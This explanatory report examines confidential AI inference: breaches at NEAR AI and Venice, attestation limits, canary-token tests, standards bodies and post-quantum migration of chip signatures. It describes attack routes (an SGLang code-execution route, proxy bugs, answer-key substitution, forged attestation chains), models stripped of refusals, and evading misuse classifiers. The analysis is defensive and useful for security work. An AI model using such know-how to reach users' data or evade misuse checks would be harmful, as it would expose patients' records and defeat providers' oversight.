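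At NEAR AI the TEE was on. The intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that served the model inside it. Miller traces the attack through three faults:

1. SGLang had an administrative route for updating a model's weights, which could turn data it received into running code.
2. NEAR AI had not set the password that should have protected this route.
3. A bug in NEAR AI's own proxy let an outside request reach it.

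NEAR AI (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including confidential ones. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and gained access to 18 AI agents, which were running on an older system without a TEE. NEAR AI replaced its credentials, patched all its inference servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers.

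Attestation would not have warned the hospital, because the approved software had loaded correctly before the attack.

NEAR AI publishes its code and configurations, and volunteers had come close to finding the fault. In August, teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, noted that SGLang's control routes needed no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them. It missed the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of Phala's dstack, and of no bug bounty that covers them.

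### What a user can check alone

With the right software, a customer can verify an attestation and confirm that the connection ends in the attested machine. The customer has to trust the chip makers and whoever wrote the checking software, but not an auditor. Apple writes that software on an iPhone, and Meta writes it in WhatsApp. Cohere's company customers can use independent tools, which makes their checks more meaningful.

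Anyone can look for flaws in published source code, but most users have to rely on somebody else to do it. Volunteer reviewers can miss flaws, as they did at Venice, a company that resells confidential inference from NEAR AI and Phala. Venice encrypts the user's prompt all the way to the TEE, but the key for encrypting the answer travels outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. Someone who controlled that server could substitute their own key and read the answers. A researcher called KTibow reported this in November 2026. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing it.

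The hospital has to take other evidence entirely on trust. It can't check how carefully NCC Group read Google's private code, or whether Google has since changed it. It also can't confirm that a data centre is physically secure, or that a provider has disclosed every incident. An auditor's word is more credible when the report names the software version, states what the audit didn't cover, and lists the findings in enough detail for others to test the fixes. By that standard, the Trail of Bits report is stronger evidence than a certificate, even though it makes the service look worse.

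### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

A provider that can't read prompts also can't search them for signs that a customer is planning a cyberattack. Inside the TEE, the model can still refuse a request, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can block a harmful prompt or answer. Outside the TEE, the provider can see how many requests an account makes and when, though WhatsApp's relay limits even this by hiding who sent each request.

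These checks are weaker against misuse that builds up over time. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, lists repeated attempts to get around safeguards and coordinated activity across several accounts among OpenAI's examples. Each request may look harmless by itself. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the report, says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. That conflicts with the design of services like Apple's, which requires the server to keep nothing after it answers.

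OpenAI's proposed solution is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026. The customer either keeps the data on its own systems or lets OpenAI store it under keys the customer controls. An automated system compares related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

The signal itself leaks a little information, since a label with 16 possible values reveals up to four bits about a conversation. That matters little if the labels concern weapons or hacking, but a provider that could secretly change the classifier could make it flag patient records that mention HIV. The hospital therefore needs the classifier and its list of labels to be part of the measured software. If the provider publishes the classifier so that anyone can inspect it, attackers can study how to evade it. Letting only a few trusted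 auditors examine it would reduce that risk, but the hospital would then depend on the auditors.

#### What the provider loses

Supporters of retention want a person to be able to read the conversation behind an alert. Without the text, a provider can't easily tell a security researcher from a criminal, and may suspend the wrong customer. When it learns of a new form of attack, it can't search past requests for earlier cases. It also loses examples that would help it improve its classifiers. Under OpenAI's approach, the customer investigates and can choose to share the data. That suits a hospital whose employee has misused the model, but a customer who is the attacker has good reason not to cooperate.

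Supporters of confidentiality can cite the Dragos findings. Stored prompts that are readable attract attackers, and a company that collects prompts for safety can have them stolen or use them for something else. Patients have not agreed to let a model developer's staff read their records, and a hospital may be unable to use a service that allows that access.

The conflict between confidentiality and preventing misuse is sharpest in NEAR AI's products. In October 2026 it launched "abliterated" models for cybersecurity, which are open models altered to remove their refusals, and it offers them to every account with confidential inference. Neither model refusals nor staff reading prompts can then serve as a safeguard, though NEAR AI says it enforces limits elsewhere. Losing these safeguards matters less than it would with a closed model, because a capable attacker could download an open model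 and run it privately anyway.

The case for keeping content is therefore strongest when a closed model has dangerous capabilities and the provider can't identify the customer. It is weak for a known hospital that summarises patient records, because checks inside the TEE and logs the hospital controls would catch much of the likely misuse without giving the provider a copy of every prompt.

### What a clean record can show

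Users' prompts may have been stolen from a service even if no theft is known. Dragos gives good reason for caution, since attackers had been taking data from some providers for months before anyone told those providers. Some attacks on confidential computing, such as Battering RAM, would also leave no evidence, and a service that keeps no logs of prompts has fewer records that could reveal a theft.

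If nobody uses the secrets planted as canary tokens, that is limited evidence that prompts aren't being stolen. Suppose the hospital sends *n* test prompts containing such secrets, and thieves steal each prompt independently with probability *p* and always use what they find. The chance that no secret is used is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 prompts, that chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. If no secret were used, the hospital could therefore be fairly confident that thieves were taking fewer than three prompts in every thousand.

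Both assumptions are doubtful. In the largest breach Dragos found, the attacker took everything during a few short periods, so 1,000 prompts sent on a quiet day would have detected nothing. The method also detects only thieves who try the keys or open the links. Someone who wanted only the patient records would have no reason to log in to an Amazon account.

A clean record is stronger evidence of security when outsiders have had access to the system and a reason to attack it. Apple's research servers and bounties provide both, so years without a serious report would be some evidence of security, but only for the versions researchers examined. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test its providers continuously, which would also address short breaches between tests.

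## Who sets the standards, and what they cover

Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere each decided what to publish about their services and who could inspect them, so a hospital has to study each service separately. Common standards could reduce that work. Several bodies are writing them, but people call four kinds of document "standards", and a buyer learns quite different things from each kind.

### Four things called a standard

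| Kind of document | What it settles | Example | What a claim of compliance tells the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface specification | How components exchange messages | TDISP | The components should work together |
| Security requirement | What a system must achieve | ETSI EN 304 223 | The supplier has accepted certain duties, though perhaps nobody has checked |
| Certification scheme | Who tests a product, and against what | Common Criteria | A laboratory has tested one version against a stated target |
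| Best-practice guide | How experts would build a system | The Confidential Computing Consortium's planned blueprints | The supplier says it took the advice |

ETSI is a European standards institute. In a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026), the government says it worked within ETSI on the standard EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for developers and deployers of AI systems.

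An accelerator could follow the PCIe specification, in a data centre that meets the ETSI baseline, even if no laboratory had checked that the chip erases one customer's data before serving the next. A certificate would help only if its security target included that check. ANSSI found that hardware vendors leave physical attacks out of their security targets, so even a certified chip might have no tested protection against them. Certificates also become outdated, because each firmware update changes the product that the laboratory examined.

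### Which body controls what

The bodies divide the work mostly by layer:

| Body | What it controls | Main documents | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI-SIG | The PCIe link between a CPU and its devices | IDE and TDISP | Published in 2020 and 2022 |
| DMTF | The messages by which a device identifies itself | SPDM | First published in 2019; version 1.4, with post-quantum algorithms, in 2025 |
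| IETF | Attestation roles, formats and internet protocols | RATS architecture (RFC 9334) | Published in 2023, as information |
| | | Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) | Proposed Standard, April 2025 |
| | | CoRIM, for reference values | Draft in last call, November 2026 |
| | | Attested TLS | Goals adopted; no protocol adopted by September 2026 |
| Trusted Computing Group | How a chip derives its identity and records its start-up | TPM 2.0; DICE attestation architecture | Published in 2014 and 2021 |
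| Open Compute Project | Shared designs and reviews for data-centre hardware | Caliptra, a security block for chips; S.A.F.E., a firmware review programme | Caliptra 1.0 in 2024; S.A.F.E. launched in 2023 |
| NIST | US cryptographic standards and security guidance | FIPS 203, 204 and 205, the post-quantum standards | Final, August 2024 |
| | | IR 8320 series on hardware security | Published from 2021; accelerators not covered |
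| ISO, with its sister body IEC | International criteria for evaluating security products | ISO/IEC 15408, the Common Criteria | Current edition 2022 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Definitions, advice and open-source projects | *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* | White paper, 2026 |

Checking one accelerator can involve most of these bodies. The chip may derive its keys by the Trusted Computing Group's method, identify itself with DMTF's messages and encrypt its link by PCI-SIG's rules. The verifier may then return a token in the IETF's format, signed with a NIST-approved algorithm. Each body's standards cover only its own layer, and none covers the hospital's question of whether the whole service keeps the record secret.

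NIST comes closest to having a remit that broad, but according to elsiejang1, writing in early 2026, it last updated its confidential computing guidance in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped the first confidential GPUs. The newest report in the series, IR 8320D, covers TEEs on CPUs and in virtual machines. Guidance on accelerators could help the US government's programme for exporting AI systems, which asks for security measures but doesn't specify any for the hardware.

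### The Confidential Computing Consortium

The Consortium, founded in 2019, cannot certify products or require anything of its members. It brings together companies that compete in chips and cloud services but need their products to work together, including AMD, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TikTok.

Much of the Consortium's practical work happens in open-source projects. Gramine runs ordinary Linux programs inside Intel's SGX, and Veraison supplies parts for building verifiers. Phala's dstack became a Consortium project in 2025. The Consortium does not vouch for the company behind a project it hosts, or for every service that uses the project. Phala joined the Consortium in October 2025 and reported its break-in 13 months later.

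Engineers from different companies also compare formats and protocols in an attestation group. A newer group works on program identities based on measured code and configuration instead of an assigned password or key.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that the governing board considered the Consortium's next goals that October. The goal that ranked first, by a small margin, focuses on "best practice technical blueprints to service CC demand". A blueprint would show an engineer how to combine a given CPU, accelerator, verifier and key service. The second goal was to work more with regulators, standards bodies and the firms that assemble systems for customers.

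The choice suits an organisation whose members sell competing products, since they can agree on advice more easily than on a test that some of them might fail. It also addresses the assembly mistakes, such as unmeasured settings and missing passwords, that caused many of the failures in deployed services. But the hospital can't use a blueprint to check whether a particular provider followed it. Before its 2026 summit, the Consortium was still saying that the industry needed vendor-neutral guidance of this kind.

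#### Grants and audits

The Consortium also set up a research fund in October 2025. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *$91,000 in Grants* announces the two winners, chosen from 35 proposals, which received $45,500 each:

- David Oswald and Qifan Wang at Durham University are studying how confidential GPU services manage the key-value cache. They want to know whether a hostile host could use timing or power measurements to learn the contents or length of a prompt, or where one request ends and another begins.
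- Chenghong Wang at Indiana University is developing Deko, a combination of hardware and software that would let people verify which inputs and privacy rules produced a dataset.

The Durham project addresses one of the largest gaps in the evidence, because earlier timing attacks on language models used machines without confidential mode. The sum is modest, less than Apple paid for a single bug in Private Cloud Compute.

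For 2026, the Consortium's technical council also proposed paying to solve one problem for each of two hosted projects. Its example was an outside security audit, which a project's own maintainers can't provide. Such audits are rare enough that two more would be a noticeable improvement.

### What a new chip maker hopes to gain

FuriosaAI joined the Consortium as a start-up member in October 2025, when its inference chip, RNGD, was in trials with large companies. The company said it wanted to contribute its knowledge of inference hardware, learn from the Consortium's work on standards, and find projects where its chips would be useful. It named trusted execution environments and data security as particular interests.

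A small chip maker has good reasons to want shared standards. Its accelerator has to work with hosts from AMD, Intel and Arm, whose engineers take part in the same standards groups. If it adopts the common formats for evidence and reference values, its customers can use existing verifiers. Otherwise, it has to build everything itself, as NVIDIA largely did, and then persuade each cloud company to support it.

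FuriosaAI has a less obvious reason too. It tells customers that they can keep control of their data by running models on their own premises. A hospital that owns its server doesn't need protection from the server's operator, but a company that licenses a model to the hospital does, because its weights will sit on a machine it doesn't control. If the chip lacks confidential computing, owners of valuable closed models may refuse to let customers run them on it.

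The announcement doesn't say that RNGD has a TEE or supports TDISP, or that a later chip will.

### The UK's call for information

In January 2026 the UK government published a call, *Secure AI infrastructure*, asking industry and researchers how to protect AI models and data in large computing installations. The call came from a joint programme of the government's technology department, its AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The programme listed eight possible research areas and asked respondents about maturity, cost, performance and ways of testing whether a proposed defence works.

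The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) answered on 27 February, a day before the deadline. Its main recommendations were:

- Use accelerators with confidential computing wherever several customers share the hardware.
- Fund research on attestation reports that work the same way for AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA.
- Have model owners keep their keys in secure hardware and release them only after attestation, as a form of digital rights management for weights.
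- Protect connections with post-quantum cryptography, and build it into attestation and key management.

A common report format would help buyers, who now need separate software for each vendor's evidence. The rest of the Consortium's answer is weaker on the government's harder questions. The government asked how to make confidential computing more resistant to side channels, but the reply on that research area discusses report formats and container software instead. The answer gives no performance figures or timetable and omits the research area on monitoring the fast links between accelerators.

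The Consortium's answer goes too far in claiming that attestation provides "cryptographic assurance of the correctness of TCB components" (TCB stands for trusted computing base). Attestation can show that those components match approved versions, but Meta's auditors found serious flaws in software that would have passed attestation.

The UK government planned to use the answers to refine its research priorities and design pilots, and said it might publish a short summary. It had listed no outcome on the call's web page by May 2026. In June, its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) announced £18 million for research on hardware security, including memory security, but the plan's description of that programme doesn't mention the call. The plan favours CHERI, a British processor design that blocks whole classes of memory errors. CHERI makes software harder to break into but does not hide a workload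 from the machine's operator, so it would not replace confidential computing.

The Confidential Computing Consortium also answered a request from NIST about AI agents. It asked NIST to define assurance levels for "Confidential AI", so that a provider could credibly show that it is technically unable to read users' data (*Securing the Agentic Future*).

### A regulator's use of the standards

Regulators can give technical standards legal weight. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, worked with Volvo, Ericsson and the security company CanaryBit to examine a plan to process video and position data from trucks in an outside cloud. IMY concluded that a TEE can count as a technical safeguard under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, if the system has the right design.

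IMY's most useful finding is that an infrastructure provider is not a "controller" of the data, the party with the main legal duties, if the customer controls both the attestation check and the encryption keys. The provider may not even be a "processor", which handles data on a controller's behalf. A hospital that leaves the check to its cloud company could lose this legal advantage as well as a technical one. IMY took the role of verifier, the party that does the check, from the IETF's architecture.

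This account comes from a post for the Confidential Computing Consortium by CanaryBit, which took part in the project and sells confidential computing. CanaryBit explains the conclusion by saying that the provider "has no technical pathway to the data". TEE.fail and Battering RAM showed that such a pathway exists for anyone who can open the server. Another regulator could accept the same legal reasoning and still decide that a particular machine doesn't qualify.

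### Why adoption figures prove little

The Consortium often cites figures suggesting that confidential computing is already common. In July 2025, the market research company IDC surveyed 600 IT leaders and found that 18% of their organisations used the technology in full production and 57% were testing it. Another 19% planned to deploy it within two years, which would leave only 6% with no such plans.

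Most of the 75% counted as "using or piloting" confidential computing are piloting it, and a pilot can be one engineer trying one virtual machine. Respondents may also define confidential computing differently. A company that rents confidential virtual machines without attesting them does not meet the Consortium's definition, but its IT director might reasonably answer yes. In the same survey, 85% named validating attestation as a challenge, so some of those who answered yes may not be validating it properly. The published figures don't separate GPUs from CPUs. The Consortium used them to advertise its 2026 summit and didn't say who paid for the survey.

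Confidential providers handled at most 0.5% of requests on OpenRouter, which gives a different impression from the survey. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of large companies, so this doesn't refute the survey, but it measures actual use rather than self-reports.

Gartner, another research company, predicts that by 2029 confidential computing will protect more than 75% of operations processed in "untrusted infrastructure". That percentage depends on what counts as untrusted. If a bank decides that it trusts its cloud company, its unprotected workloads are no longer counted and the percentage rises. Even if the forecast is correct, widespread use would not show that the technology works.

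### Do vendors write the rules without enough outside review?

In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference, Egan (2025) objected that hardware vendors and cloud providers were developing the protocols for AI workloads "with limited input from the broader security community". Egan said outside experts were needed on attestation and key management, links between accelerators, and the protection of device memory. Egan works for a firm that creates technology companies and so may have an interest in finding unmet needs.

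The Consortium has not published a reply to Egan. It would probably point out that its projects are open source, that start-ups can join, and that it now pays university researchers to look for leaks. It could add that competitors have a motive to find faults in each other's proposals.

That reply works better for some layers than for others. At the IETF, anyone can read the drafts and join the mailing lists, and an outside researcher's formal analysis stopped the group from adopting a flawed design for attested TLS. The Linux code for TDISP is also public, and developers from rival companies review each other's patches. PCI-SIG, by contrast, gives its specifications to members and charges everyone else. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the H100's protocol from its driver, three years after the chip shipped.

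Egan's criticism is therefore strongest for the parts inside and between accelerators, which also handle the hospital's record in plaintext. Openness also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for flaws. The Consortium's public proof of concept for attested TLS still contained the relay flaw. A grant programme that funds two projects a year is a start, but chip makers could do more by paying for reviews of their firmware before customers depend on it.

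### What no standard settles yet

#### Reference values for closed firmware

CoRIM will give chip makers a common format for their lists of approved measurements. It does not require them to publish their firmware's source code, or require anyone else to confirm that the firmware is safe.

Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, an approved security company reviews a vendor's firmware and publishes a short report that includes the firmware's hash. A verifier could then use the hash to check that an outsider has reviewed the firmware, in addition to checking the vendor's signature. Vendors join voluntarily, though, and the hospital still has to trust the reviewer.

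#### Clusters of accelerators

TDISP does not cover proprietary links between accelerators, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. UALink, an open specification that a group of companies published in 2025, gives other chip makers an alternative to NVLink, but a standard for the link does not settle how to assess everything connected to it.

Suppose 72 GPUs serve one model and one of them reports old firmware. A standard for clusters would have to specify whether the whole rack fails, whether that GPU may stay if it holds no prompts, and what happens when a technician later replaces it. The proposed result format for Intel virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs avoids these questions by assuming that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other. Speakers at the Consortium's 2026 summit described "confidential systems" that span CPUs, GPUs, networks and storage. This is the industry's goal, but each vendor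 still decides what its own rack reports.

#### A conformance test for buyers

To check whether a device keeps data confidential, a laboratory would need to try to read memory left by a previous customer, turn on debugging features during a session, and change a locked setting to see whether the device stops at once. The hospital could not learn this from a test that only checks whether two devices exchange the right messages. The laboratory would also have to publish the firmware version it tested and the attacks it did not try.

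In October 2025 ANSSI found no Common Criteria evaluation even for the CPU platforms, which are much older than confidential GPUs. The Consortium also saw a gap in early 2026, when it asked NIST for assurance levels. At the Consortium's summit later that year, Ivan Krstić of Apple presented a private alternative, a four-level scale for trustworthy AI inference, and argued that most systems in use reach the first level at best. His scale may be sound, but Apple runs one of the services it would rank. A buyer needs levels that are set by a body that sells no such service and applied by an independent laboratory.

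### Replacing the signatures inside the chips

A signed attestation report is trustworthy only if nobody can work out the chip's private key from its public key. Most current chips use elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break.

An attacker who could do that would not need to steal a key from a server, as TEE.fail did:

1. The attacker takes the manufacturer's public root key, which is in its published certificates, and computes the private key.
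2. The attacker invents a chip and signs a certificate for it.
3. The invented chip "signs" a report with approved measurements and the hospital's nonce.
4. The hospital's verifier finds a valid chain and accepts the report.

The attacker needs no hardware and can imitate any chip from that manufacturer. Revoking one stolen key would not help, because the attacker can certify another.

Someone who records the hospital's encrypted traffic today can decrypt it once a method of breaking the encryption becomes available, and a patient's record may still be sensitive in 30 years. The risk to signatures starts later, because a forger can fool only checks made after obtaining a method of forging them. But chips stay in use for years, so the keys inside them have to stay secure for that long.

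NIST's 2024 standards include ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The new signatures are much larger than elliptic-curve ones. A chain like the H100's, with five certificates and a signed report, contains six signatures and five public keys. Together these take up about 1 kilobyte with P-384, a common elliptic-curve method, and about 41 kilobytes with the strongest version of ML-DSA. The increase would hardly matter for a server that attests once at start-up, but the small security processors inside a chip have little memory to spare.

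How quickly a confidential service can change depends on the component:

| Component | What has to change |
|---|---|
| The hospital's connection to the service | Software at both ends |
| The verifier and the signed lists of reference values | Software, and new signatures from the chip maker |
| The SPDM session with the device | Firmware at both ends, if the chip can run the new algorithms |
| The device's identity key and its first start-up code | Usually the chip itself |

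Firmware could create an ML-DSA key on an older chip, but something has to certify that key. If the old elliptic-curve identity certifies it, an attacker who can forge that identity's signatures can certify a false ML-DSA key.

#### What the December announcements changed

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. It told them to list their public-key algorithms and identify equipment they can't patch, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an earlier executive order moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that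 the agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An accelerator whose permanent start-up code can check only elliptic-curve signatures would be an example.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of the reason for the hurry. The weaknesses their models had found are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up their own migration, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

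Chip makers and buyers find it harder to plan because the companies haven't named the algorithm. If the companies had named it, a chip maker whose products don't use it could have kept to its schedule. Nobody outside a small group can rule out that the signatures in current accelerators are affected, so it is prudent to treat every older public-key algorithm as suspect. The discovery also weakens the assumption that these algorithms are safe until someone builds a large quantum computer. Others could find the same weaknesses, since the flaws have always been there and American companies are not the only ones with capable models.

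The companies' mid-2027 deadline is realistic for connections and other software, but they didn't say whether it covers the identity keys in the accelerators they use. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) backs the government's guidance. Its eight signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not AMD, Intel or NVIDIA, whose keys anchor most attestations of confidential GPUs.

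Chip makers also shouldn't build in one new algorithm and assume it will last. In a separate result published the same week, Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the method breaks neither in practice, but that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions instead. If a chip signed with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a forger would have to break two unrelated kinds of mathematics, though each SLH-DSA signature takes at least 7.9 kilobytes. The verifier must also require both signatures, because if it accepts either one, an attacker only has to forge the weaker.
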